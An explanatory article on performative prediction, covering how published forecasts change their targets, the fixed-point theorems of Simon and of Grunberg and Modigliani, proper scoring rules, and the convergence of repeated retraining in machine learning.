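# Performative prediction: how publishing a forecast changes what it forecasts

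## How a forecast can change its own target

A performative forecast is one whose publication or use changes the probability or size of what it forecasts. The problem arises in forecasts of human behavior, because people can read the forecast and act on it. Economists argued about it in the 1920s, sociologists and philosophers of science took it up after the Second World War, and machine learning researchers have studied it since 2020 as "performative prediction".

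A traffic forecast can change the traffic it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of the machine-learning work, describes a service that predicts light traffic on a certain route. Drivers then switch to that route, and traffic on it grows. The road might have stayed clear if nobody had heard the forecast. By contrast, forecasting a solar eclipse does not affect the eclipse, although the announcement may fill hotels along the path of the shadow, and anyone forecasting hotel bookings would have to allow for that. The sociologist Robert Merton (1948) drew the same contrast in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, using the example of Halley's comet, whose orbit predictions do not affect.

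### The response function

A response function gives, for each forecast that someone might publish, the outcome that would follow. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner write it as y = R(ŷ), where ŷ is the forecast and y the outcome; a forecast is perfect when the two are equal. For an event that either happens or does not, the function gives a probability. Its simplest form is a straight line:

outcome = a + b × forecast

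Here a is the outcome that follows a forecast of zero, and b is how much the outcome rises when the published forecast rises by one unit.

Suppose that 1,000 cars an hour would cross a bridge if the traffic service published no forecast, and that publishing a forecast of 1,000 would not change anyone's plans. Suppose also that the number of cars that cross is a + b × the published forecast, with b = −0.6, so that every extra 100 cars in the forecast persuade 60 drivers to stay away. Then a must be 1,600, and a published forecast of 700 cars leads to 1,600 − 420 = 1,180 crossing. Publishing that forecast increases its error from 300 cars to 480. Such a forecast is called self-defeating because publishing it moves the outcome away from it.

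In another example, a street festival would draw 1,000 visitors, and b is +0.6 because people like a crowd (which makes a equal to 400). If the organisers forecast 700, then 820 people come, and the error shrinks from 300 to 120. The forecast is self-fulfilling because publishing it moves the outcome toward it. If b were 1 and a were 0, any number the organisers announced would come true, however carelessly they chose it. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, regard this as the main danger of self-fulfilling forecasts, because when a forecast comes true, nobody receives a signal that something went wrong. If b is 0, as with the eclipse, the outcome is a, whatever anyone publishes.

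Real response functions need not be straight lines. Depositors may ignore a small estimated risk that their bank will fail but rush to withdraw their money at a slightly larger one, in which case the function has a jump in it. A forecast can also count as performative without making an outcome certain. Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, illustrates this with an imaginary election. Smith leads Jones by nine votes, and ten undecided voters will each toss a coin to decide their vote. Jones can win only if all ten tosses go his way, a chance of 1 in 1,024. An analyst then announces on television that Jones will win, and 18 people who had meant to stay at home turn out to vote for him. Jones now leads by nine, so Smith needs all ten tosses to win. Either man could still win, but the announcement has raised Jones's chance from under 0.1% to over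 99.9%. Kopec therefore defines the phenomenon by a change in probability and allows it to come in degrees.

### Four routes from forecast to outcome

The response function records how far an outcome moves and leaves out why. The reasons differ a good deal, and so do the remedies.

Individuals often respond to a forecast by adjusting their plans for their own reasons. The drivers above want a quick journey and are not trying to prove the traffic service right or wrong. These adjustments tend to defeat the forecast when people compete for something that crowding spoils, such as road space, but they can also fulfil it. King and Mertens describe an experiment, published in 1968, in which Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson gave every child in an elementary school a disguised intelligence test, picked about a fifth of the children at random, and told the teachers that these children's scores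 predicted remarkable gains. Eight months later, the named children had gained significantly more on the same test than the rest. Because the children were chosen at random, the forecast contained no information about them, and the likely explanation is that the teachers treated them differently. Later reviewers have warned against overstating the size of the effect.

A shared expectation works in another way, because each person's best choice depends on what the others will do. Merton's example is an imaginary bank in 1932, solvent and well run, whose depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent. A depositor who trusts the bank's accounts still has reason to withdraw if enough others are about to, since no bank can repay everyone at once. As more depositors withdraw, the bank fails and the rumour comes true. If everyone had expected the others to leave their money in the bank, that outcome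 would have been just as stable.

Sometimes an authority acts on a forecast that the people it concerns never see. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) compares two hospital models. One estimates the risk that a patient will return soon after discharge. A high score prompts staff to arrange follow-up care, so the patient stays well and the forecast turns out wrong. The other estimates the risk of death, and a high score can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies. A lender who charges a higher rate to an applicant with a poor credit score can similarly cause the default that the score predicted.

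Whether a police forecast fulfils or defeats itself depends on how crime is measured. King and Mertens consider a system that marks an area as a future crime hotspot, which leads a captain to send extra patrols there. More officers record more offences, so if the target is recorded crime, the forecast fulfils itself even if nobody in the area behaves differently. If researchers measured crime independently of the patrols, and the patrols deterred offenders, the same forecast would defeat itself.

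Finally, someone with a stake in the result, such as money or reputation, may deliberately try to make the forecast come true or fail. This steering by the audience differs in purpose from the driver's detour, because the driver only wants to get home and doesn't care whether the forecast comes true.

Performative prediction is related to two better-known ideas. According to Goodhart's law, a statistic loses its value as a measure once people make it a target. A forecast can be performative without any target or reward, as long as its audience acts on it. In the Lucas critique, published in 1976, the economist Robert Lucas warned that statistical relations estimated under one government policy can break down under another, because people revise their expectations when the policy changes. In performative prediction, the forecast itself disturbs the relation.

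### Calibration and scoring

Most ways of judging forecasters were developed for events like rain. The basic requirement is calibration, which means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, it should rain on 30% of the days to which a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. Calibration alone is a low standard, because in a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster can say "30%" every morning and be perfectly calibrated.

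The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, distinguishes this forecaster from a better one. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, counting 1 for rain and 0 for no rain, so lower scores are better. A forecast of "30%" scores 0.7² = 0.49 on a wet day and 0.3² = 0.09 on a dry one, which averages 0.21 over the year. A forecaster who said "100%" before every wet day and "0%" before every dry one would also be calibrated, and would score 0.

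Could a forecaster who truly believes in a 30% chance do better by shading it? Stating 50% costs 0.25 whatever the weather. Stating 10% costs 0.81 with probability 0.3 and 0.01 with probability 0.7, which again averages 0.25. Both are worse than 0.21, and the reason is general. If p is the stated probability and q the true one, the expected score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term is zero when p equals q. The second is the uncertainty of the event, which the forecaster cannot change. A proper scoring rule is a way of paying forecasters under which they do best by stating their true beliefs. One example is to pay a fixed fee minus the Brier score.

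All of this assumes that q doesn't depend on p, which is true for rain. When publication affects the event, q equals R(p), so both terms depend on p, and a forecaster may gain by making the outcome more certain as well as by describing it correctly.

Calibration also changes its meaning, because the observed frequencies now come from outcomes that occur after people have heard the forecasts. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, observes that forecasts can shape outcomes so that they behave exactly as if they had been drawn from the stated probabilities. Anyone who later checks the record might then conclude that the forecaster was very good at predicting the outcomes and had no influence on them.

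Publishing a forecast can also make it harder to test the theory behind it. Kopec imagines an economist with a worthless theory who predicts that Smith's bank will collapse; customers hear of it, withdraw their savings, and the bank collapses. If publication was certain to cause the collapse, the collapse was equally likely whether the theory was true or false, so it is no evidence either way. It is harder to correct for a forecast that only partly influences the outcome. In another of his examples, three voters, A, B and C, choose between two candidates by tossing coins, and an analyst tests the hypothesis that A will vote for X by predicting that X will win. If the prediction is not published, X wins with probability 3/4 if the hypothesis is true and 1/4 if it is false, so an X victory favours the hypothesis by three to one. If the announcement leads B to vote for X outright, the probabilities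 become 1 and 1/2, and the same victory favours it by only two to one. Other reactions by the voters can raise the ratio to four or lower it to 3/4, and at 3/4 a correct prediction counts against the hypothesis that produced it. An analyst who does not know how the voters reacted cannot tell which ratio to use.

### Morgenstern, Merton and Buck

King and Mertens credit the logician John Venn with noting in 1866 that published generalisations about human conduct may influence that conduct. The Austrian economist Oskar Morgenstern used this idea against the whole forecasting profession in his 1928 book *Wirtschaftsprognose* ("economic forecasting"). The book grew out of a stay at Harvard, where the Harvard Economic Service was using what it called its ABC curves to look for regular patterns in business. In *Fortune Tellers*, the historian Walter Friedman (2014) separates two complaints in Morgenstern's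 book. The first is that an economy is too complex for such patterns. The second, which would apply even to a perfect statistician, is that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure".

Morgenstern illustrated the problem with Sherlock Holmes's pursuit of Professor Moriarty, in which each man tries to guess what the other will do, knowing that the other is guessing too. He thought that the paradox had no solution and that more than two players would make it worse. He returned to it in the book on game theory that he published with John von Neumann in 1944. The comparison is limited as an argument against forecasting, because Moriarty needs Holmes to be wrong, whereas most people who read an economic forecast are not the forecaster's opponents. Their reactions may well leave the forecast roughly right or make it more accurate.

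Twenty years later, Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a false view of a situation that provokes new behaviour, which then makes the view true. He illustrated the idea with a bank run, but he wanted to explain racial discrimination in the United States. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions because they considered them strikebreakers. Thousands of those excluded were out of work after the First World War and took strikers' jobs, the only ones open to them. As evidence that exclusion had caused the strikebreaking, Merton noted that Black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared from industries whose unions had since admitted Black workers. He discussed the opposite case, which he called the "suicidal prophecy", only in a footnote.

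Merton's definition requires the prophecy to start out false, but King and Mertens drop that condition. A teacher's confidence may cause a pupil's success even if something else would have spurred the pupil to succeed without it. Biggs (2009), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, lists later names for Merton's idea, including Karl Popper's "Oedipus effect" and "Barnesian performativity".

Philosophers of science preferred the term "reflexive prediction", which Roger Buck defined most fully in a 1963 paper. *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) gives his four conditions: (1) the prediction's truth or falsity would have been different had its publicity been different; (2) people needed that publicity to hold the beliefs they acted on; (3) they believed the prediction and acted on it, or would have done so on hearing it; and (4) something about the publicity or its effects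 was abnormal, or at least unexpected. Grünbaum (1963), in *Comments on Professor Roger Buck's Paper "Reflexive Predictions"*, thought the last condition perceptive, but it seems to exclude a forecast that appears on schedule every month and moves its target every time, which is the case that matters most in practice.

Harel's own complaint is about the first condition, because nobody can observe what would have happened without publication. He proposes comparing a theory's predictions of the same quantity at different times. If they were right until people began to believe and act on them, the reaction may have made the later ones wrong. Researchers can measure this, but anything else that changed between the two dates could also explain the difference, so they still have to reason about what would have happened without publication.

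Buck's usual example was wheat, and some invented prices show why Morgenstern's conclusion seemed so hard to escape. Suppose growers expect $100 a tonne and plan to plant so much that the price would be $60. An economist foresees this and publishes $60, so growers switch land to other uses and the price comes out at $90. If the relationship is a straight line, these two points give price = 135 − 0.75 × forecast. If the economist allows for the reaction and publishes $90 instead, growers plant more and the price is $67.50. Publishing $67.50 brings about $84. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, answering Buck in *Reflexive Prediction*, traced the belief that correct public prediction might be impossible to this endless correction. But the economist can avoid it here by publishing a forecast of about $77, which brings a price of about $77.

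## When a correct public forecast exists

The $77 forecast for wheat is a fixed point, meaning a forecast that is correct once people have reacted to it. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, asked when such a forecast exists. They distinguished private forecasts, which change nothing because nobody acts on them, from public forecasts, which may change a great deal. The American social scientist Herbert Simon asked the same question about elections in a paper published that year. Perdomo notes that Simon had learned of the problem from Friedrich Hayek. All three researchers concluded that if the outcome must lie between two limits and responds continuously to the forecast, that is, without jumps, then at least one forecast will be correct after publication.

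This answered Morgenstern's complaint about reactions but not the one about the economy's complexity. Grunberg and Modigliani assume that someone can make a correct private forecast, and they conclude that the main difficulties of social forecasting "turn out to be those of private prediction" (reprinted in Rochberg 1967, *Some Comments on the Problem of Self-Affecting Predictions*).

### Crossing the diagonal

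The proof for a single number can be drawn, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner show in their account of Simon's argument. The bottom edge of a square represents every vote share that a pollster might publish for a candidate, from 0 to 100%, and the side represents the share that she then receives. The diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right contains all the points where the two numbers are equal.

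On a graph of the response function, the diagonal marks the points where the candidate's result equals the published forecast. If the forecast is 0%, her result cannot be lower, so the curve starts on or above the diagonal. If the forecast is 100%, her result cannot be higher, so the curve ends on or below it. A curve with no breaks must therefore touch the diagonal at least once, and a forecast published at that point will match the result.

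Let F be the forecast and R(F) the outcome that follows. The gap R(F) − F is zero or more when F is 0, and zero or less when F is 100. If R is continuous, so is the gap, and by the intermediate value theorem it must equal zero for some F from 0 to 100.

Continuity guarantees that a correct forecast exists only if the outcome also has limits. Suppose that a charity's donors always give $1,000 more than the published forecast. Their response is continuous, but no forecast is correct, because the graph of the response runs parallel to the diagonal and never meets it. Vote shares cannot always exceed the forecast in this way, because they cannot go above 100%.

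Many forecasts contain several numbers that affect one another. If an economist forecasts the prices of wheat and barley together, growers who give up wheat may plant barley and lower its price, so the economist cannot correct the two figures one at a time. An election with three candidates raises the same difficulty. Each possible forecast is a point in a triangle, and the response function maps every point of the triangle to a point in the same triangle. The argument for a single number, which relies on a curve crossing a diagonal, no longer applies.

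For these cases Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon could use a theorem of the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer. It applies to a region that is bounded, includes its edge and has no holes or dents. Any continuous rule that sends each point of such a region to a point in the same region leaves at least one point where it was. For example, if you crumple a sheet of paper without tearing it and lay it on an identical flat sheet, with no part hanging over the edge, some point of the crumpled sheet lies directly above its counterpart on the flat one. So some pair of wheat and barley price forecasts is correct for both crops at once, provided that both prices have limits and respond to the forecasts without jumps.

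### The election case in numbers

Simon considered two reactions to polls: the bandwagon effect, in which voters move toward a candidate they expect to do well, and the underdog effect, in which they move away from that candidate.

Suppose that 40% of voters would choose a candidate if nobody published a forecast, and that every point of support in a published forecast wins her another fifth of a point:

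vote share = 40 + 0.2 × forecast

Suppose 40% of voters intend to vote for a candidate, and each percentage point in a published forecast of her vote share adds 0.2 points to her actual share. This is a crude model of a bandwagon effect, since even a forecast of defeat wins her some votes, but it keeps the arithmetic short. If a pollster who knows only the voters' original intentions publishes 40%, the candidate will get 48%. If the pollster publishes 50%, the forecast will be correct, because 40 + 0.2 × 50 = 50.

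In another town, 60% would vote for the candidate if nobody published a forecast, but voters there have a taste for underdogs:

vote share = 60 − 0.2 × forecast

Here the forecast of 60% would have been correct if it had stayed private. Publishing it lowers her vote to 48%, so in a two-candidate race she loses an election she would otherwise have won. The correct public forecast is again 50%, since 60 − 0.2 × 50 = 50.

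For any straight line with intercept a and slope b, the correct forecast is a/(1 − b), as long as b is not 1 and the answer lies within the possible range. This gives 40/0.8 in the first town and 60/1.2 in the second. For the wheat prices, it gives 135/1.75, or about $77.

The same numbers show what becomes of the endless correction that seemed to make public forecasting hopeless. In the first town, allowing for the voters' reaction to a forecast of 40 adds 8 points to the vote. Allowing for their reaction to those 8 points adds 1.6, then 0.32, and so on. The corrections go on for ever, but they add up to a finite number:

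40 × (1 + 0.2 + 0.2² + 0.2³ + …) = 50

Rochberg proposed treating such hierarchies of expectations as a power series, which adds up the effects of every layer. In his example, a president announces that he expects share prices to fall. Some investors believe him and sell, others sell because they foresee that selling, and others sell because they foresee the second group's selling. If each layer's effect is a fixed fraction of the one before, the total is finite and easy to calculate.

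A correct forecast can still have a large effect. In both towns, publishing 50% turns a clear result into a tie.

### A threshold with no correct forecast

Continuity fails when people act on a forecast only once it passes a certain level. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a stylised example from the Covid-19 pandemic, in which a government introduces social distancing if and only if the published chance of an outbreak is above one half. Social distancing prevents the outbreak, which is otherwise certain.

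If the forecaster publishes 80%, the government acts and the true chance of an outbreak falls to zero. If the forecast is 20%, or even exactly 50%, the government does nothing and an outbreak is certain. On the square, the response function follows the top edge up to one half and then jumps to the bottom edge without touching the diagonal. Every possible forecast is therefore wrong by at least 50 percentage points.

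This forecaster knows exactly what outcome would follow from publishing each number and could privately predict the result correctly every time, even though no published forecast would be correct. The main difficulty here therefore cannot be private prediction. Continuity is the only one of Grunberg and Modigliani's assumptions that fails.

Their two conditions are sufficient for a correct forecast but, as they noted, not necessary. A correct forecast can exist even if the response function jumps. Suppose that depositors ignore any forecast that puts the chance of a bank failure at one half or less, and all withdraw their money if the forecast is higher. The response function jumps up, and both 0% and 100% are correct forecasts. More generally, if a higher forecast never lowers the outcome, a correct forecast exists however many jumps there are. The curve starts on or above the diagonal and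 ends on or below it, and it can cross without touching the diagonal only by jumping down, which requires a self-defeating reaction.

Suppose instead that ministers never act on a forecast of 40% or less, always act on one of 60% or more, and become steadily more likely to act in between. At a forecast of 50% they act with probability one half, so the chance of an outbreak is 50% and the forecast is correct. But a forecast of 48% produces a 60% chance of an outbreak, and one of 52% produces a 40% chance, so a forecast only two points away from 50% is wrong by twelve points.

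Boeken and his co-authors recommend forecasting what will happen under each policy, so that the government's choice of policy no longer makes the forecast wrong. Perdomo keeps a single forecast but draws it at random, which can restore calibration even where a small change in the forecast makes the response jump.

Grunberg and Modigliani thought that the world normally met their conditions for a correct public forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, took up their question in a model of a whole economy whose members trade under uncertainty. He found that unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, later claimed only that a correct forecast exists in most self-defeating cases. Neither theorem establishes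 how often each kind of response occurs, which would require measurements of real audiences.

### Aubert's objections

The mathematician Karl Egil Aubert thought Simon had no right to assume continuity, because votes come in whole numbers and Brouwer's theorem is about quantities that can vary by any amount, however small. The cosmologist John Barrow made the same objection in his book *Impossibility*, and when a reviewer replied that he had missed the point, he repeated it in a letter to the *Times Higher Education Supplement*. In *In short*, Barrow (1998) wrote that the theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices".

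For a very small electorate, a correct public forecast may not exist. If the only voter always does the opposite of what the forecast says, a candidate who is forecast to get one vote gets none, and a candidate who is forecast to get none gets one.

Even if the objection holds, some forecast for a large electorate will usually be wrong by only a few votes. Suppose there are a million voters, and the forecast, stated as a number of votes, is raised from zero to a million one vote at a time. When the forecast is zero, the actual vote is at least as high as the forecast, and when the forecast is a million, the actual vote is no higher, so at some step the difference between them reaches zero or changes sign. If adding one vote to the forecast never changes the actual result by more than 100 votes, the difference changes by at most 101 at that step, so the forecast just before or just after it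 is wrong by at most 50 votes. That is 0.005% of the electorate, far less than any poll's margin of error.

Even in a large electorate, a public forecast may be far off if all voters react at the same point. If 100,000 supporters stay at home as soon as the forecast shows their candidate ahead, the best available forecast may be wrong by about 50,000 votes. Simon's argument therefore requires voters to change their minds at different forecasts. Cukierman (1986), in *Asymmetric Information and the Electoral Momentum of Public Opinion Polls*, gives a model in which this happens. Voters care about the candidates' positions and also about their ability, which only some voters can judge. The others treat a good poll as a sign of ability. Among these less informed voters, some position on the left–right scale divides one candidate's supporters from the other's. When a poll slightly raises their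 opinion of a candidate, the dividing line moves slightly, and only the voters close to it switch. The total therefore changes smoothly even though each voter makes an all-or-nothing choice. This result depends on Cukierman's assumption of a continuous spread of voters, which is a reasonable approximation for a national electorate but not for a committee of nine.

Probability forecasts avoid the problem of whole numbers. An outbreak either happens or does not, but an expert's belief about it can take any value from 0 to 100%. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call a prediction a fixed point if it matches what the expert believes after making it. By this definition, even the contrary voter can have a correct forecast. If the published chance that she will vote for the candidate is p, and she responds by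 voting for the candidate with probability 1 − p, a forecast of 50% is right. But if she always votes for the candidate when the forecast is 50% or lower and never does when it is higher, she behaves like the government in the threshold case, and no forecast is right. Someone therefore still has to show that the probability responds to the forecast without jumps.

Aubert also doubted that pure mathematics can establish facts, even facts about what is possible. This objection is weaker against Simon's theorem than against the use people made of it. The theorem is conditional, so a voter or a government with a threshold doesn't contradict it. Morgenstern had claimed that reactions must always falsify a public forecast, and mathematics can refute that claim by supplying one consistent example. But Grunberg and Modigliani also claimed that real markets normally meet the conditions, and no theorem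 could support that claim about how growers and buyers behave.

Aubert thought the proof was unnecessary in any case, because everyone knows from experience that some published election forecasts come true. But many of those forecasts may have come true because hardly anyone reacted to them, and the dispute was about forecasts that do change what people do.

### When several forecasts are correct

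The curve has to touch the diagonal at least once, and may touch it several times. Suppose a newspaper forecasts what share of a bank's depositors will withdraw their money this week. A forecast of up to 30% worries few people, and 10% withdraw. Between 30% and 70%, each extra percentage point in the forecast adds two points to withdrawals. Above 70%, everyone who can get to the bank goes, and 90% withdraw. The curve is roughly S-shaped and meets the diagonal three times, so a forecast of 10%, 50% or 90% would be correct.

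If the bank holds enough cash to repay 30% of its depositors, it survives after a forecast of 10% and fails after either of the other two. A newspaper would be exactly right whether it published 10% or 90%, so accuracy gives it no reason to prefer either number, but its choice in effect decides whether the bank survives.

The forecast of 50% is correct but more fragile. If the newspaper publishes 49%, 48% withdraw. If it publishes 48% instead, 46% withdraw, and continuing to replace each forecast with the withdrawal rate it produces leads through 42%, 34% and 18% to 10%. Starting from 51% leads up to 90% in the same way. If a forecaster misjudges the response by one point near 50%, the error doubles, but near 10% or 90% the same mistake has no effect on withdrawals.

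*A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) traces the difference between such cases to two kinds of people. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers choosing between two roads. "Trackers" do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. In a population of only trackers, the paper's model has a continuous range of possible outcomes, and any forecast within it comes true if everyone believes it. A private forecast may be impossible in the same population, because expectations can shift abruptly and nothing else fixes the result. This is the opposite of the threshold case, where only private forecasts could be correct.

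Palacio-Vera imagines a forecaster who announces that seven-eighths of a group will cooperate, knowing that the actual share will be half the announced share. The forecaster privately expects seven-sixteenths and is right, but the announcement is wrong. Palacio-Vera concludes that no correct public forecast is possible here. But if the actual share is always half the announced share, a forecast of zero would be correct, although a forecaster who wanted cooperation would probably not want to publish it.

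### Finding the forecast

The proofs by Simon and by Grunberg and Modigliani show that a correct forecast exists but, as Perdomo points out, give no efficient method for finding it. To calculate it, the forecaster has to know the response function. Palacio-Vera stresses that in a market this means knowing every equation that links expectations to prices, as well as how far people will believe the forecast.

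In the wheat example, the correct forecast depends on how much growers believe it. The price was 135 − 0.75 × the price that growers expected, and growers expected $100 before the economist spoke. If they believe the forecast completely, the correct one is about $77. If they only half trust it, and so expect a price midway between the forecast and $100, the price is 97.5 − 0.375 × forecast, and the correct forecast falls to about $71. An economist who has a correct theory of the wheat market but wrongly assumes that growers fully trust the forecast will publish $77 and see a price of about $69, an error of about $8.

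The market does not always correct a forecaster's mistake. Palacio-Vera describes a 1964 extension of Grunberg and Modigliani's work by the economist Rothschild, in which growers plant each year according to expected prices. A perfect public forecast lets prices settle through smaller and smaller swings under suitable conditions, but with an imperfect one they never reach equilibrium.

Palacio-Vera's own model is more encouraging when a large share of the population are hermits. In it, people revise their expectations each period by a fraction of their last error. Their behaviour then settles at a level that depends on their incentives and not on what they first expected. A forecast of that level eventually comes true even if people doubted it at first, and the forecaster doesn't need to know how many did. The model suits repeated choices such as a daily commute, but not a single election,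 because voters can't correct their expectations and vote again.

Repeatedly correcting a forecast can also fail when a correct forecast exists. Take the ministers who become steadily more likely to act as the forecast rises from 40% to 60%. Suppose a health agency publishes a forecast every winter, can somehow measure the chance of an outbreak that resulted, and publishes that figure the next winter. It starts with 48% and finds that the chance was 60%. When it publishes 60%, the ministers are certain to act and the chance falls to zero. The agency then publishes 0%, which makes an outbreak certain, and then 100%, which prevents one. It keeps alternating between 0% and 100%, although 50% would have been correct every winter.

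## Learning from data that earlier forecasts have changed

The health agency went wrong because it fitted each winter's forecast to an outcome that the previous winter's forecast had caused. Companies do something similar with machine-learning models. When a model becomes less accurate, they usually retrain it on recent data, which include any reactions people had to the old model. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out when repeated retraining converges to a stable model. Their paper, *Performative Prediction*, founded the machine-learning study of the problem.

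### A bank that learns from its own loans

The paper opens with a bank that, like the lender described earlier, makes risky applicants more likely to default by charging them higher interest rates. The bank therefore trains its next model on borrowers whose rates the current model helped to set. Applicants may also react before they borrow, for example by closing credit lines to improve their scores.

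A model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, written together as θ. For each θ, the distribution map D gives the data D(θ) that the bank would collect after deploying the model with those parameters. These data include the applicants' characteristics and whether they defaulted, so the distribution map describes a whole population, whereas the response functions above gave a single number.

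To compare models, the bank needs a loss, which is a penalty for each prediction. One choice is the squared error used in the Brier score. Let Risk(θ, D) be the average loss of model θ on data D. A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

A model θ is performatively stable if no alternative θ′ does better on the data that θ produced:

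Risk(θ, D(θ)) ≤ Risk(θ′, D(θ)) for every θ′

It is performatively optimal if no alternative does better when each is judged on the data it would itself produce:

Risk(θ, D(θ)) ≤ Risk(θ′, D(θ′)) for every θ′

An invented example shows how the two can differ. Suppose all applicants look alike to the bank, so it assigns everyone the same probability of default, p. A higher p means a higher interest rate, and the share of borrowers who default is 0.16 + 0.2p. A forecast of 20% is stable, because 20% of borrowers then default, and its average squared loss is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If the bank forecasts 10% instead, 18% default. The forecast is 8 points too low, but the average loss falls to 0.08² + 0.18 × 0.82 = 0.154, the lowest that any forecast can reach. Cheaper loans lead to fewer defaults, and rarer defaults are less uncertain, which lowers the loss by more than the error raises it.

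When the model is a single number and the loss is squared error, a stable forecast is the same as a fixed point. Real models make a prediction for each applicant, using a formula that may be too simple to get everyone right. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that a stable model may then be wrong about many people, as long as no other model of the same kind fits the data better. The bank can check stability by refitting the model to its own records and seeing whether it changes. It can't check optimality this way because the records don't show what borrowers would have done under a different model, which is why Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers.

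### When retraining settles down

Repeated retraining starts with any model θ₀. The bank deploys it, waits for people to react, and collects the resulting data. It then finds the model θ₁ with the lowest average loss on those data, deploys that, and starts again. In general,

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises Risk(θ, D(θₜ))

A stable model is one that this procedure leaves unchanged. In the lending example, a bank that first forecasts 0% sees 16% of its borrowers default. It then forecasts 16% and sees 19.2% default, then 19.84%, and so on toward 20%.

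Whether this works depends on three quantities. The first, ε, is the sensitivity of the data. When the parameters change by one unit, the data move by at most ε. The distance between two sets of data is the smallest average movement of data points that turns one into the other. The second, γ, measures how sharply the loss curves as the parameters change. If γ is above zero, the loss is strongly convex, so it is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. The third, β, is the smoothness of the loss, which is the most that its slope can change when a data point moves by one unit.

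Suppose the bank tries two different starting models whose parameters are a distance d apart. The data that follow differ by at most εd, so the slope of the average loss at any point differs by at most βεd. Because the loss is a bowl with curvature of at least γ, a change in slope of that size moves its lowest point by at most βεd/γ. After one round of retraining, the two models are therefore at most εβ/γ times as far apart as they were before. If

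ε < γ/β

this multiplier is below 1, and every round brings all possible starting points closer together. They must then converge on one stable model, and the distance to it shrinks by at least the same factor in each round.

For squared error, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is that ε is below 1. If the response function is a straight line, ε is the absolute value of its slope. In the town that favors underdogs, where the vote share was 60 − 0.2 × forecast, a pollster who starts at 60% gets 48%, then 50.4%, then 49.92%. Each error is a fifth of the one before, and the forecast settles at 50%.

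Now suppose that voters react six times as strongly:

vote share = 110 − 1.2 × forecast

The correct forecast is again 50%, since 110 − 1.2 × 50 = 50. But a pollster who starts at 60% gets 38%, then 64.4%, then 32.7%, then 70.7%. Each error is 1.2 times as large as the one before and in the opposite direction. The ninth correction reaches 0%, the lowest possible vote share, and from then on the forecasts alternate between 0% and 100%.

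This pollster's forecasts would have converged if the corrections had been smaller. If each new forecast is the average of the last forecast and the last result, the forecasts go from 60% to 49%, 50.1% and then 49.99%. This works because the reaction is self-defeating, so the forecast and the result fall on opposite sides of the fixed point. If the slope were +1.2, the result would always be farther from the fixed point than the forecast, in the same direction, and even a tiny correction toward the result would make the next forecast worse. The general condition is the same in both cases because ε measures only the size of the reaction.

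Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining can fail if any one of their three assumptions is dropped. If the loss is a straight slope instead of a bowl, the best-fitting model lies at one end of the permitted range, and retraining can jump between the two ends forever, however weakly people react to the forecasts. This surprised machine learning researchers, because in ordinary training a bowl-shaped loss only makes the search faster.

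The researchers also tested retraining in a simulation based on credit records of 18,357 people. The simulated applicants could alter three of their ten recorded characteristics, including how many credit lines they had open, and did so to lower their predicted risk. Retraining converged within a few rounds when these characteristics were hard to change, but failed to converge when they were easy to change. A variant that makes one small correction after each deployment also converged when the characteristics were harder to change. None of those cases met the condition under which theory guarantees convergence, so the condition is stricter than necessary. But the researchers wrote the rule for how applicants reacted and assumed that altering one's records has no effect on whether one defaults, so the simulation tests the algorithm and provides no evidence about real borrowers.

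### How far a stable model can be from the best one

A bank that has reached a stable model may still want to know how much it is missing. Let d be the distance between the parameters of the stable model and those of the optimal one. On the data that the stable model produced, moving a distance d away from it raises the average loss by at least γd²/2, because of the bowl shape. Moving also changes the data by at most εd. If L is the most that the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit, this shift in the data can lower the average loss by at most Lεd. The optimal model must gain at least as much as it gives up, so γd²/2 ≤ Lεd, and therefore

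d ≤ 2Lε/γ

In the first lending example, L is 1, ε is 0.2 and γ is 2, so the optimal forecast must lie within 20 percentage points of the stable one. The actual gap is 10 points.

When people react strongly, the bound permits a large gap, and a stable model can be very poor. Suppose that when the forecast default rate is p, the share of borrowers who default is 0.2 + 0.6p. Retraining still converges because 0.6 is below 1, but it settles at a forecast of 50%, which has an average loss of 0.25, higher than any other forecast. Forecasts of 0% and 100% lead 20% and 80% of borrowers to default, respectively, and both have an average loss of 0.2. Performative risk is concave in this example, even though the loss on any fixed set of data is convex.

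*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the algorithms developed since 2020, reports that finding the optimal model is usually much harder than finding a stable one. Retraining can reach a stable model using only the data that the latest model produced, but finding the optimal one requires working out how people would react to models that nobody has deployed.

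Researchers have tried two main approaches. One is to deploy different models and use the results to narrow the search. After each deployment, the bank can calculate how any other model would have performed on the same data. If it also knows how sensitive the data are to changes in the model, it can rule out some models without trying them. This still takes a great many deployments when the model has many parameters. The other approach is to estimate a formula for the distribution map and choose the model that performs best under it. This needs far less data, but if the formula has the wrong form, some of the error will remain however much data the bank collects.

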